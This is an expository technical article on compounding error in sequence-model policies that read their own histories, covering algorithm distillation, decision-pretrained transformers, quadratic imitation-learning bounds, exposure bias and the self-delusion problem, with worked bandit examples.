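# Compounding Error in Sequence-Model Policies That Act on Their Own Histories

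## How in-context learners are trained and what they see when they act

An in-context learner is a sequence model, usually a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), that improves at a new task by reading a record of its past actions and their results. Its weights stay fixed while the record grows, and it chooses each new action by reading the longer record. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the title's term for this behaviour and expect performance to improve as the input accumulates information about the task. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a later survey by Run and Ding (2026), includes fixed weights in the definition and allows the input to contain almost anything, provided that the model adapts only through that input.

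Researchers mostly train in-context learners on histories that another algorithm produced. Once the model is deployed, its input is a history of its own actions. A poor early action stays in that history as input to later decisions, so one mistake can lead to others. Compounding error is the loss that this feedback adds to the loss the same mistakes would have caused in isolation. Researchers disagree about how much compounding error to expect from in-context learners and how to fix it.

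### Tasks, histories and regret

The simplest task in this literature is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. At each step, the learner picks one of a fixed number of arms and receives a random payoff (*Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, 2020). It does not know which arm has the highest average payoff and can find out only by trying them, which means sometimes passing up the arm that looks best so far.

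A Markov decision process adds a changing situation. The learner starts in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. An episode ends after a set number of steps. A bandit is the special case with a single state and one-step episodes. A typical test problem with states is Dark Room, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used: the agent stands in a 9-by-9 grid, knows its own coordinates, and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a goal square that it cannot see. Episodes last 20 steps. The goal stays put from one episode to the next, so an agent that can read its earlier episodes can walk straight there. (Strictly, the hidden goal makes this a partially observed process.)

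A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over actions. An in-context learner's policy takes in the whole history. In the notation of Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, the history before action $t$ is

$$H_t = (X_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, X_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, X_t),$$

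where $X_t$ is what the learner observes before acting, $a_t$ is the action and $o_t$ is the outcome, including the reward. In a plain bandit there is nothing to observe beforehand and the history is just a list of pulls and payoffs. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps over which the model acts.

The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost relative to always taking the best action:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[g_t].$$

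Here $g_t$ is the expected reward of $a_t^*$, the best action for someone who knows the task, minus that of $a_t$, the action the learner took. If one arm has an average reward of 0.8 and another 0.3, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret. Regret grows in proportion to $T$ if the learner never finds the better arm, and its curve flattens if the learner does.

### Two training recipes

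Both standard recipes train the model to predict the next action. The model takes a history as input and assigns a probability to each possible action, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the target action's probability. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90 per cent and about 2.3 when it is 10 per cent. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss. Rewards appear only in the input, and the loss has no term for earning them.

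Algorithm distillation (AD), which Laskin and colleagues introduced, trains a model to reproduce the whole course of another algorithm's learning:

1. Draw a task at random and run a source algorithm on it from scratch. The source can be a bandit rule or an ordinary reinforcement-learning method that updates its own network as it goes.
2. Save everything in order, from the first clumsy attempts to the competent late ones. This is a learning history.
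3. Repeat for many tasks. For Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 such histories.
4. Train a transformer to predict each action of the source from the part of the history that came before it.

With $N$ histories, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid H_t^{(n)}\big).$$

The source improves over its history, so a model that predicts the next action well has to predict behaviour that is slightly better than the preceding behaviour in its input. This is how a fixed network can come to contain something like a learning rule. The input has to span several episodes because a single short episode contains little improvement to copy. Processing full histories with a transformer takes a lot of compute, so Laskin and colleagues trained on segments of them.

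The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) comes from Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, and it drops the idea of copying a learner:

1. Draw a task and let some policy collect a set of interactions in it.
2. Work out the optimal action for that task and attach it as the label. In a task with states, draw a query state as well and label that.
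3. Train the transformer to predict the label from the first interaction alone, from the first two, and so on up to the full set.

In their main bandit experiment, Lee and colleagues drew tasks with five arms, gave each arm a mean between 0 and 1, and generated histories of up to 500 pulls, choosing the arms' frequencies at random and often giving extra weight to one arbitrary arm. The label was the arm with the highest true mean, which the trainer knows from having created the task. The label therefore comes from a privileged expert, a teacher with information that the history does not reveal. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* that because the model learns which action to take from the label, the history can come from any policy, even a random one. By contrast, AD trained on a random policy would learn to act at random.

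Each recipe involves two streams of actions, one in the history that the model takes as input and one that the model has to predict. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, distinguish the context algorithm, which generates the history, from the expert algorithm, which supplies the targets. In AD these are the same algorithm, so the source's seventh action is the target at step 7 and part of the input at step 8. In DPT the targets never enter the history, so the history may show arm 4 pulled forty times in a row while the target is arm 2 throughout.

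### Deployment, and the histories it produces

After training, the model starts a new task with an empty history. In the bandit loop that Chen and colleagues describe, the model outputs a distribution over actions and samples one. At first, this distribution reflects only what the model learned in training about such tasks in general. The environment then returns a reward, and the model reads the history with the new action and reward added before choosing again.

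AD runs the same way, except that its history has a fixed length, so the oldest steps drop out as new ones arrive. In tasks with states, Lee and colleagues add to DPT's record one whole episode at a time. DPT also has an offline mode, in which the model reads a finished dataset supplied by the user and does not add its own actions to it.

Because the model samples its actions, it will choose one to which it assigns 2 per cent probability about once in fifty tries, however good the model is. This randomness is also how DPT explores, so an occasional inferior pull is part of the design.

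Wang and colleagues write the processes that generate training and deployment histories in the same form, which makes it easy to see where the two differ. Let $f$ be whatever chose the actions in the recorded histories (the source algorithm in AD, the collecting policy in DPT), $\mathrm{TF}_\theta$ the trained model, and $\gamma$ the unknown task.

| | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | $X_t \sim \mathbb{P}_\gamma(\cdot)$ | $X_t \sim \mathbb{P}_\gamma(\cdot)$ |
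| Action in the history | $a_t = f(H_t)$ | $a_t = \mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_t)$ |
| Outcome | $o_t \sim \mathbb{P}_\gamma(\cdot \mid X_t, a_t)$ | $o_t \sim \mathbb{P}_\gamma(\cdot \mid X_t, a_t)$ |
| Next history | $H_{t+1} = (H_t, a_t, o_t, X_{t+1})$ | $H_{t+1} = (H_t, a_t, o_t, X_{t+1})$ |

One row differs, but the loop applies it at every step, and each new history contains all the earlier choices. The two losses inherit the difference. Write $\ell$ for the loss on a single prediction and average over tasks as well as histories:

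$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{H_t \text{ from } f}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(\mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_t), a_t^*\big)\right]$$

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{H_t \text{ from } \mathrm{TF}_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(\mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_t), a_t^*\big)\right]$$

(For AD, the source's action replaces $a_t^*$.) Both lines use the same model, target and penalty. Training lowers the first average, but the user's results depend on the second, which can be high even when the first is low. Testing on held-out records does not reveal the gap, because $f$ generated those records too. The trainer cannot record the right histories in advance, because they depend on final weights that do not exist yet. Wang and colleagues respond by mixing histories from the partly trained model into later rounds of training.

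If an AD model copied its source perfectly, the gap would disappear, because $\mathrm{TF}_\theta$ would equal $f$ and the two columns of the table would coincide. A DPT model trained perfectly on random histories would still have a gap, because it learns to concentrate on good arms and so produces histories unlike those it trained on. Lee and colleagues list this among their sources of mismatch, noting that online prompts come from the model itself. Whether this mismatch does any harm depends on how the model behaves on histories that were rare in training.

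### A wrong pull at step 3

A two-armed bandit can show how such a history arises. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.3; otherwise the reward is 0. The source algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), pulls each arm once. Then, at each step $t$, it pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log t / N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of times arm $i$ has been pulled (*A survey on multi-player bandits*, 2022). The bonus favours arms that the algorithm has tried less.

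Suppose arm A gives a reward at step 1 and arm B gives none at step 2. At step 3, each arm has been pulled once, so their bonuses are equal and UCB chooses A for its higher average reward. It chooses A again at step 4 whether or not A gave a reward at step 3, because A outscores B by 2.18 to 1.67 if it did and narrowly, by 1.677 to 1.665, if it didn't. Every recorded history that begins with a reward from A and none from B therefore continues with A at steps 3 and 4.

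Suppose an AD model trained on such records gives A a probability of 98 per cent at step 3. In one out of fifty deployments that open this way, it will choose B instead. If B again pays nothing, the history becomes "A paid, B failed, B failed". UCB never produces this history, though a source that randomises its choices occasionally would. UCB would still choose A next, since the scores at step 4 would be 2.67 for A and 1.18 for B. But the model has had no training on this history, and at least two rules fit the records equally well at step 4 wherever the first two payoffs differed. The model could have learned "pull the arm that paid" or "repeat the pull from step 3". Both rules choose the same arm on every such history in the records, so their training loss there is the same. On the model's own history, the first rule chooses A and the second chooses B.

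A model that follows the first rule loses 0.5 in expected reward, while one that follows the second and keeps repeating itself up to step 100 loses 49. The training data at step 4 is consistent with the second rule, but a real transformer need not learn it, and the records from later steps, where UCB does switch arms, are evidence against it.

### Two older names for the mismatch

Researchers first encountered this problem in robotics, in imitation learning, where a controller learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions in the situations the expert encountered. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from a human driver to stop at a yellow light. The driver's previous action almost always predicts the current one, so the controller learns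 to rely on it. When the controller later brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and it keeps braking.

Spencer and colleagues class this as covariate shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on, but the right answer for each input stays the same. Past actions can cause this shift by changing the state of the world and, in some policies, by being part of the input themselves. They are always part of an in-context learner's input. In a bandit, they can cause the shift only in this second way, since pulling an arm doesn't change any of the arms.

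Language models are trained to predict each word from correct preceding words, but in use they continue from words they generated themselves. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) connects it to imitation learning. If the text so far is the state, the next word is the action, and appending that word is the change of state, then ordinary language-model training is behaviour cloning with a particular loss.

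AD fits this account closely because the actions it is trained to predict become its next inputs, as words do in a language model. DPT fits it only in part because its training labels are not added to the history. Both also receive feedback from the environment, which could help them, whereas a language model writing a story receives only its own words. When a bandit learner pulls the wrong arm, its history records that arm's true payoff along with the choice.

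In both fields, training can be off-policy, using histories that another agent produced, or on-policy, using the learner's own histories. The basic forms of AD and DPT are off-policy. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies the choice between the two for learners that, like AD and DPT, gain information about the task as the episode goes on.

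The literature offers three accounts of what the mismatch does. According to Spencer and colleagues, each mistake leads to inputs that the training data covered less well, which makes further mistakes more likely, and in the worst case total loss grows with the square of the horizon. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to faulty inference. A model that learned from an informed expert's actions treats its own sampled actions as the same kind of evidence, and so infers things about the task from what were only guesses. Lin and colleagues' analysis suggests that a model can avoid both problems and perform about as well as the algorithm it imitates, if it imitates the whole mapping from histories to actions closely enough and its training records are sufficiently like those the algorithm would produce.

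## The view that small errors grow with the length of the history

The quadratic worst case goes back to *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which derived a regret bound of that form for policies trained by ordinary supervised learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) stated the result in terms of mistakes. A classifier that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states its expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps on the states it visits itself.

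Both papers deal with policies that take only the current state as input. The argument doesn't depend on that, so it also applies to in-context learners, with histories in place of states.

### From error per step to total cost

Let $f$ be the source algorithm and $\mathrm{TF}_\theta$ the model that imitates it. Suppose that at every step, on histories that $f$ produced, the model picks a different action from $f$ with probability at most $\epsilon$. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the reward, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Suppose the two run side by side on the same task with the same random numbers, so that they get the same rewards for as long as they choose the same actions.

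1. Until they first disagree, their histories are identical. The model is still reading a history that $f$ could have produced, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at any particular step is at most $\epsilon$.
2. Adding up these chances, the probability that they have diverged by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon t$.
3. After that, the assumption gives no information about what the model does. In the worst case it pays 1 more than the source at every remaining step, so the expected extra cost at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon t$.
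4. Summing over the steps gives

$$J(\mathrm{TF}_\theta) - J(f) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon t \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, increasing $T$ from 100 to 1,000 raises the bound a hundredfold, from about 5 to about 500. The maximum possible cost at $T = 1{,}000$ is 1,000. If each mistake added cost only at the step where it occurred, the totals would be 0.1 at $T = 100$ and 1 at $T = 1{,}000$.

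(Ross and colleagues have $T^2\epsilon$, about twice as much, because their $\epsilon$ is an average over the steps. A mistake at step 1 can spoil $T$ steps and a mistake at step $T$ only one, so the same average does more harm if the mistakes come early.)

The premise suits algorithm distillation, whose training loss is computed on the source's own histories. If the source is deterministic, that loss also bounds $\epsilon$ from above, because a model that gives the source's action probability $p$ disagrees with the source with probability $1-p$, which never exceeds $-\log p$. A decision-pretrained transformer's training loss doesn't give this guarantee, because the policy that collected its histories isn't the policy it learns to imitate.

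*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a quadratic rate for a small language model that learns from a larger one's reasoning. It applies the rate to the total variation distance between the two models' complete outputs, which looks like a mistake, because by step 2 above that distance is at most $\epsilon$ times the length. The rate is quadratic only when a cost accumulates over the steps after the models diverge, and the dispute is about how much it accumulates. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, and work by Lin and colleagues on in-context learners avoid the quadratic rate by requiring accurate imitation of whole trajectories.

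### A history that never resets

In ordinary behaviour cloning, $T$ is the length of an episode, and errors stop compounding when the robot returns to its starting position. Dark Room, for example, is a grid task with 20-step episodes. For a policy that reads only the present episode, with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound on extra cost is 0.21 per episode, or 10.5 over fifty episodes. An in-context learner that reads all fifty episodes acts on a single history of 1,000 steps, so its bound is 500.

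The environment resets in both cases, but the in-context learner's input doesn't. A policy that reads only the current state may also return to a familiar state mid-episode, after which the mistake no longer affects its actions. A policy that reads the full history can't recover this way, because every later history contains the mistake. Algorithm distillation is a partial exception, since the mistake eventually drops out of its fixed-length input. By then, though, the input consists of actions that the model chose while the mistake was still in its input.

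This makes in-context learners unusually exposed to compounding error, but it doesn't show that their errors compound. A model may handle a history well if the history is new to it only in irrelevant respects.

### When the worst case happens

A learner that comes close to the bound is easy to build. In one example, a bandit has two arms, one of which always pays 1 and the other always 0. The source tries arm A first, then pulls the paying arm from step 2 onwards. Two models copy it, but at each step from step 2, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of slipping and pulling the wrong arm. After a slip, one model returns to the paying arm, with the same chance of slipping again, while the other keeps pulling the wrong arm for ever.

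| Steps | Reward lost by the model that goes back | Reward lost by the model that repeats | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 500.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 9,500 |

(The last bound takes into account that a probability can't exceed 1.) Both models have the same training loss, as did the two rules that fitted the UCB records at step 4, but here it's because the source never slips. More data from the same source wouldn't distinguish the models either.

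Ross and colleagues cite two earlier proofs that the quadratic rate is attainable. One, by Matti Kääriäinen in 2006, concerns a model that learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item and then has to use its own output instead. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12,$$

or about 284 for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$. A model that copies the previous symbol of a constant sequence, with probability $\epsilon$ of flipping it, gives exactly this figure: one flip makes every later symbol wrong until another flip puts things right. The other example is Ross and Bagnell's own, in which the learner's cost is $(1-\epsilon T)$ times the expert's plus the full $T^2\epsilon$.

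The indistinguishable models are an instance of a more general problem, which Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) study in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*. They consider programs that forecast a series of numbers by feeding each prediction back in as input. They prove that if the best one-step forecaster's own predictions take it outside the contexts in the training data, then two forecasters can have the same one-step error and still disagree about the value two steps ahead. In their experiments, the self-generated inputs drifted away from real ones, and a simple classifier generally got better at telling the two apart as the forecast went on. The effect was strong on ETTh1, a benchmark of electricity-transformer readings, and weak on a weather dataset.

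What softens the bound is recoverability. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon.$$

If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and growth is again quadratic in $T$. If the expert can return to its usual course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and growth is only linear in $T$. Recovery seems very easy in bandits. In the example above, a wrong pull loses 1 and the source would go straight back to the paying arm, so $u = 1$.

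Yet the model that repeats its slip still loses 368. The catch is that this theorem's $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the *learner's own* histories, where that model disagrees with the source about 37 per cent of the time. Put 0.37 into the formula and out comes roughly 370, as it should. Recoverability describes what the source could do with the learner's history. Whether the learner does the same is a separate matter, and training on the source's records doesn't measure it. (DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduce in the same paper, trains on the learner's own states for this reason.)

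Mistakes also differ in how much they matter. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) bounds exposure bias using a separate weight for each deviation from the teacher. The weight can be interpreted by considering what would change if one token were forced at one point in the text and the teacher wrote everything else. If the forced token makes little difference, a student that prefers it does little harm. This is a finer measure than one $u$ for the whole task, but the result assumes that probabilities don't vanish and that the teacher's text covers the student's well enough. Those assumptions exclude the bandit example, where the source has zero probability of producing the harmful histories.

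### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements with the expert is a sensible measure of error when the choice is among five arms. It fails for a real-valued action such as the torque on a robot's joint, because a learned controller will practically never output exactly the expert's number. Then $\epsilon$ is 1 and the quadratic bound is useless, however good the controller is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner with $n$ noise-free samples of a well-behaved function can get within about $1/n$ of it and still expect to disagree with it everywhere. Error in such actions should instead be measured by the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, which can multiply from one step to the next.

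One of their examples shows how. A system has a single number $x$ as its state, which should stay near zero, and evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\, x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is now the control action. The learner knows $\rho$, which is greater than 1, but not the sign. Suppose it sets $u_t = k x_t$. Each step then multiplies a deviation by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign, and no choice of $k$ makes both smaller than $\rho$ in size. With $\rho = 1.05$, a deviation of 0.001 can become 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

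The main theorem is more surprising, because it concerns systems in which disturbances die away by themselves. It has these assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic and smooth. So are the system's dynamics, which the learner doesn't know.
- The learner has $n$ recorded demonstrations and no further contact with the expert or the system.
- The effects of a disturbance shrink exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all.
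- The learned policy is "simple": it reads only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state.

Under these assumptions, there are problems where a learner can reduce its error on the expert's data to a small $\delta_n$, but every method that returns a simple policy has an error, when that policy is run, of at least a constant times $1.05^T\delta_n$, up to a ceiling. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations, so the learner can't tell which one it faces. The expert for each system would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the expert poorly.

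Simchowitz and colleagues also ran standard methods on the system from the proof. The behaviour-cloning policy performed worse in use as training went on, even though its validation loss fell. Random actions beat every learned policy in the long run. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better than plain cloning, and better still when they committed to several actions at a time.

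For in-context learners, the quadratic bound is the relevant one on most of the tasks in the previous section, because those tasks have only a handful of discrete actions. An in-context learner also isn't "simple", because it reads its history. In the one-number example, the history is enough to solve the problem, since after one step the learner can work out the sign from the old state, the action and the new state.

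A second theorem covers systems that are unstable without control. There the error can grow as $2^T$, up to a constant ceiling, even for policies that depend on the whole history. The theorem requires the state to have enough dimensions (at least 43 for 100 steps) that the learner can't find the dangerous direction in time. But it compares the learner with an expert that already knows how to stabilise the system. A source algorithm that had to learn the system while acting would face the same bound, so the theorem doesn't predict a gap between a distilled model and its source. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and its recorded states are sufficiently spread out.

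### Separating compounding from ordinary error

A model can do badly over a long run simply because it imitates badly at every step. To isolate the part due to compounding, Arora and colleagues defined excess accumulated error. Take the source's probability for an action, divide it by the model's, and average the logarithm of this ratio over the source's choices. This loss is zero for a perfect copy. Let $E_{\text{source}}$ be its expected total over $T$ steps on the source's histories and $E_{\text{own}}$ its total on the model's own. Then

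$$\text{ExAccErr} = \frac{E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{source}}}{E_{\text{source}}} \times 100\%.$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.02 per step on the source's histories, for a total of 2 over 100 steps. On its own histories, the loss is 0.02 per step for the first 50 steps and 0.05 per step for the other 50, for a total of 3.5, which is an excess of 75 per cent. A model with twice the loss at every step in both conditions would have totals of 4 and 7 and the same excess. With disagreements as the loss, the excess over 1,000 steps is about 36,700 per cent for the bandit model that repeats its slip and zero for the model that goes back.

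Arora and colleagues applied the measure to the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each passage to a length of up to 512 tokens. Accumulated error grew nearly as the square of the length. The excess was 61 per cent when the model always chose the most likely next token, and 25 per cent when it sampled from a somewhat flattened distribution. The decoding method doesn't affect the loss on human text, so the gap between these figures comes from the different contexts the model generated.

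Held-out loss was a poor predictor of the average error on the model's own text. Its correlation with that error was only 0.40, compared with 0.9997 for error on human text.

This is evidence of mild compounding. An excess of 61 per cent means that total loss is about 1.6 times what it would be without compounding, so the part that grows with the square of the length is still smaller than the part that grows in proportion to it. In the worst case, the excess at these lengths would be tens of thousands of per cent. The measurement also has a weakness. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so Arora and colleagues substituted those of a GPT-2 that they had trained further on Wikipedia, and its probabilities may be unreliable for another model's repetitive text.

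Researchers who train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher) have an easier time, because they can compute the teacher's probabilities after any text. They still use the measure in this form. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, found a lower excess when the student also imitated the teacher's intermediate layers, although they worked only with small models. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) uses the measure for models that handle images as well as text, and *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for long chains of reasoning.

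None of these works measures an in-context learner acting for reward, though the measurement should be simpler there. If the source algorithm is a formula such as UCB, anyone can run it on the model's own history and see exactly which action the formula would have chosen.

### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

The best-known version of this view is a calculation about language models, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, then an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a 100-token answer is entirely right 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

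This argument is different from Ross and Bagnell's, and weaker. It assumes that errors are independent, so one error doesn't change the chance of the next and errors don't compound. The expected number of errors in $n$ tokens is just $ne$. The dramatic conclusion comes from treating an answer with one bad token as worthless, which assumes that no error is recoverable. The argument also assumes that $e$ is the same for every token.

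Arbuzov and colleagues object that errors are neither uniform nor independent. They cite work in which only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text really depended on distant context. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, and get easier as the text goes on. Their alternative has two error rates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

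where $k$ is the number of key tokens. With 90 key tokens in 1,000, a 1 per cent error rate on those and none on the others, the answer is right 40 per cent of the time.

That is a large improvement at 1,000 tokens, but accuracy still falls exponentially with length. If key tokens remain 9 per cent of the text, a 10,000-token text has 900 of them, and the answer is right about once in 8,500 attempts. The gentler curves in the paper require $k$ to grow more slowly than $n$, or to stop growing once the important facts are in place. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but as texts keep getting longer it contradicts their other prediction, that the proportion of key tokens is "small and stable", because a stable proportion makes $k$ grow in proportion to $n$.

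Their point about independence is right, and it invalidates the formula $(1-e)^n$. The quadratic bound still holds, because adding up the chances of a first disagreement doesn't require independence. Dependence can also reduce or increase later errors. Arbuzov and colleagues note that language models routinely correct earlier tokens with later ones. But they also describe how, after a model gets a key token wrong, the following tokens stay consistent with the mistake, so the model repeats its error in fluent but false text. The two-rate model doesn't settle which happens more often, because no one has yet measured $k$ and both error rates together on a single benchmark.

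## The view that the learner mistakes its own actions for evidence

The quadratic bound allows for a model that keeps repeating a mistake, but it doesn't explain why one would. Ortega and colleagues give an explanation that doesn't depend on unfamiliar histories or a poor fit. If an expert who knew the task chose the actions in the training records, those actions are evidence about the task, and a model has to use them as evidence to predict the expert well. In deployment, the history contains the model's own actions instead. These are only guesses, but the model treats them as if the expert had chosen them, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

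### A prize and a frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, and a model fits them perfectly.

The model is a faultless forecaster of the expert. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert opens one. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

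When the model chooses, it has no information about which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Every record that begins with box 1 continues with a prize, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same after choosing box 2, but the true probability is 1/2 in either case.

Write $\theta$ for what the expert knew, here the location of the prize, and $a$ for the action. Conditioning on the action means applying Bayes' rule as if the expert had chosen it. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so once the model has picked box 1,

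$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

Treating the action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, means assuming that it was chosen independently of $\theta$. The action is then no evidence of where the prize is, so $P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = 1/2$.

Once an outcome $o$ arrives, the two posteriors are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\;\underbrace{P(a \mid \theta)}_{\text{the term that differs}}\;P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

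$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\;P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The marked term is the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would choose $a$. It belongs in the calculation if the expert chose the action and has no place there if the model did. The outcome term appears in both lines, so a learner can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. (If the model can observe $\theta$ directly, the two posteriors agree, because the action has nothing left to reveal.)

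Over many steps, the correct rule is to treat all past actions as interventions and all past outcomes as ordinary evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that this amounts to Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a $\theta$ in proportion to its probability given the outcomes, then does what the expert would do if that $\theta$ were true. People often complain that sequence models don't understand the effects of their own actions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) follows Ortega and colleagues in attributing this problem to conditioning on actions that should be treated as interventions.

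The example doesn't cover what happens when the model opens its box and finds the frog. The expert never found a frog, so this history has zero probability in the records, and the conditioning formula gives 0/0. The model has now mistaken its own choice for evidence and also reached an unfamiliar history. Separating these two problems requires an expert who sometimes opens the wrong box. Every possible history then appears in a large enough set of records, and any remaining error comes only from the model's inference from its own choice.

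### A failure that raises confidence

Swamy and colleagues study an expert of this kind in what they call the causal bandit. At the start of each episode, the environment picks one of $K$ arms uniformly at random as the correct one. The expert knows the correct arm and pulls it with probability $1-\epsilon_{exp}$; otherwise, it pulls one of the other arms at random. Each pull produces feedback, positive for the correct arm and negative for the rest, but with probability $\epsilon_{obs}$ the feedback is flipped. The learner has to imitate the expert without knowing the correct arm.

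Let $c$ be the correct arm and $\pi^E$ the expert's policy. The two posteriors over $c$ after a history $h_t$ are

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid c)\,P(o_i \mid c, a_i),$$

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} P(o_i \mid c, a_i).$$

The off-policy version is correct for histories that the expert produced, and the on-policy version is correct for histories that the learner produced. Each learner then acts by averaging the expert's policy over its posterior.

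In an example with five arms, the expert errs 10 per cent of the time and feedback is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Every arm starts with a probability of 0.2. The learner first pulls arm 3, at random, and gets negative feedback.

- **Off-policy.** If arm 3 is correct, the expert would pull it with probability 0.9 and the feedback would be negative with probability 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.18. If some other arm is correct, the expert would pull arm 3 with probability 0.025 and get negative feedback with probability 0.8, a weight of 0.02. There are four such arms, so the posterior on arm 3 is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.
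- **On-policy.** The weights are 0.2 for arm 3 and 0.8 for each of the others, so the posterior on arm 3 is 0.2/3.4, or about 0.06.

The failure has more than tripled the probability that the failed arm is the right one. For a pull by the expert, this would be sound reasoning. Someone who is right nine times out of ten chose arm 3, and the feedback is wrong one time in five, so the feedback is the likelier culprit. Nobody competent chose arm 3 in the learner's history, though, and further failures only make matters worse:

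| Failed pulls of arm 3 in a row | Off-policy posterior on arm 3 | On-policy posterior on arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

Swamy and colleagues describe the mismatch as covariate shift in the space of histories. Under the usual definition of covariate shift, the right answer for each input stays the same, but here it depends on who produced the history. After "arm 3, negative", the right action is to pull arm 3 again if the expert produced that history and to pull a different arm if the learner did. A model that receives only the history can't answer differently in the two cases, and training teaches it to pull arm 3 again.

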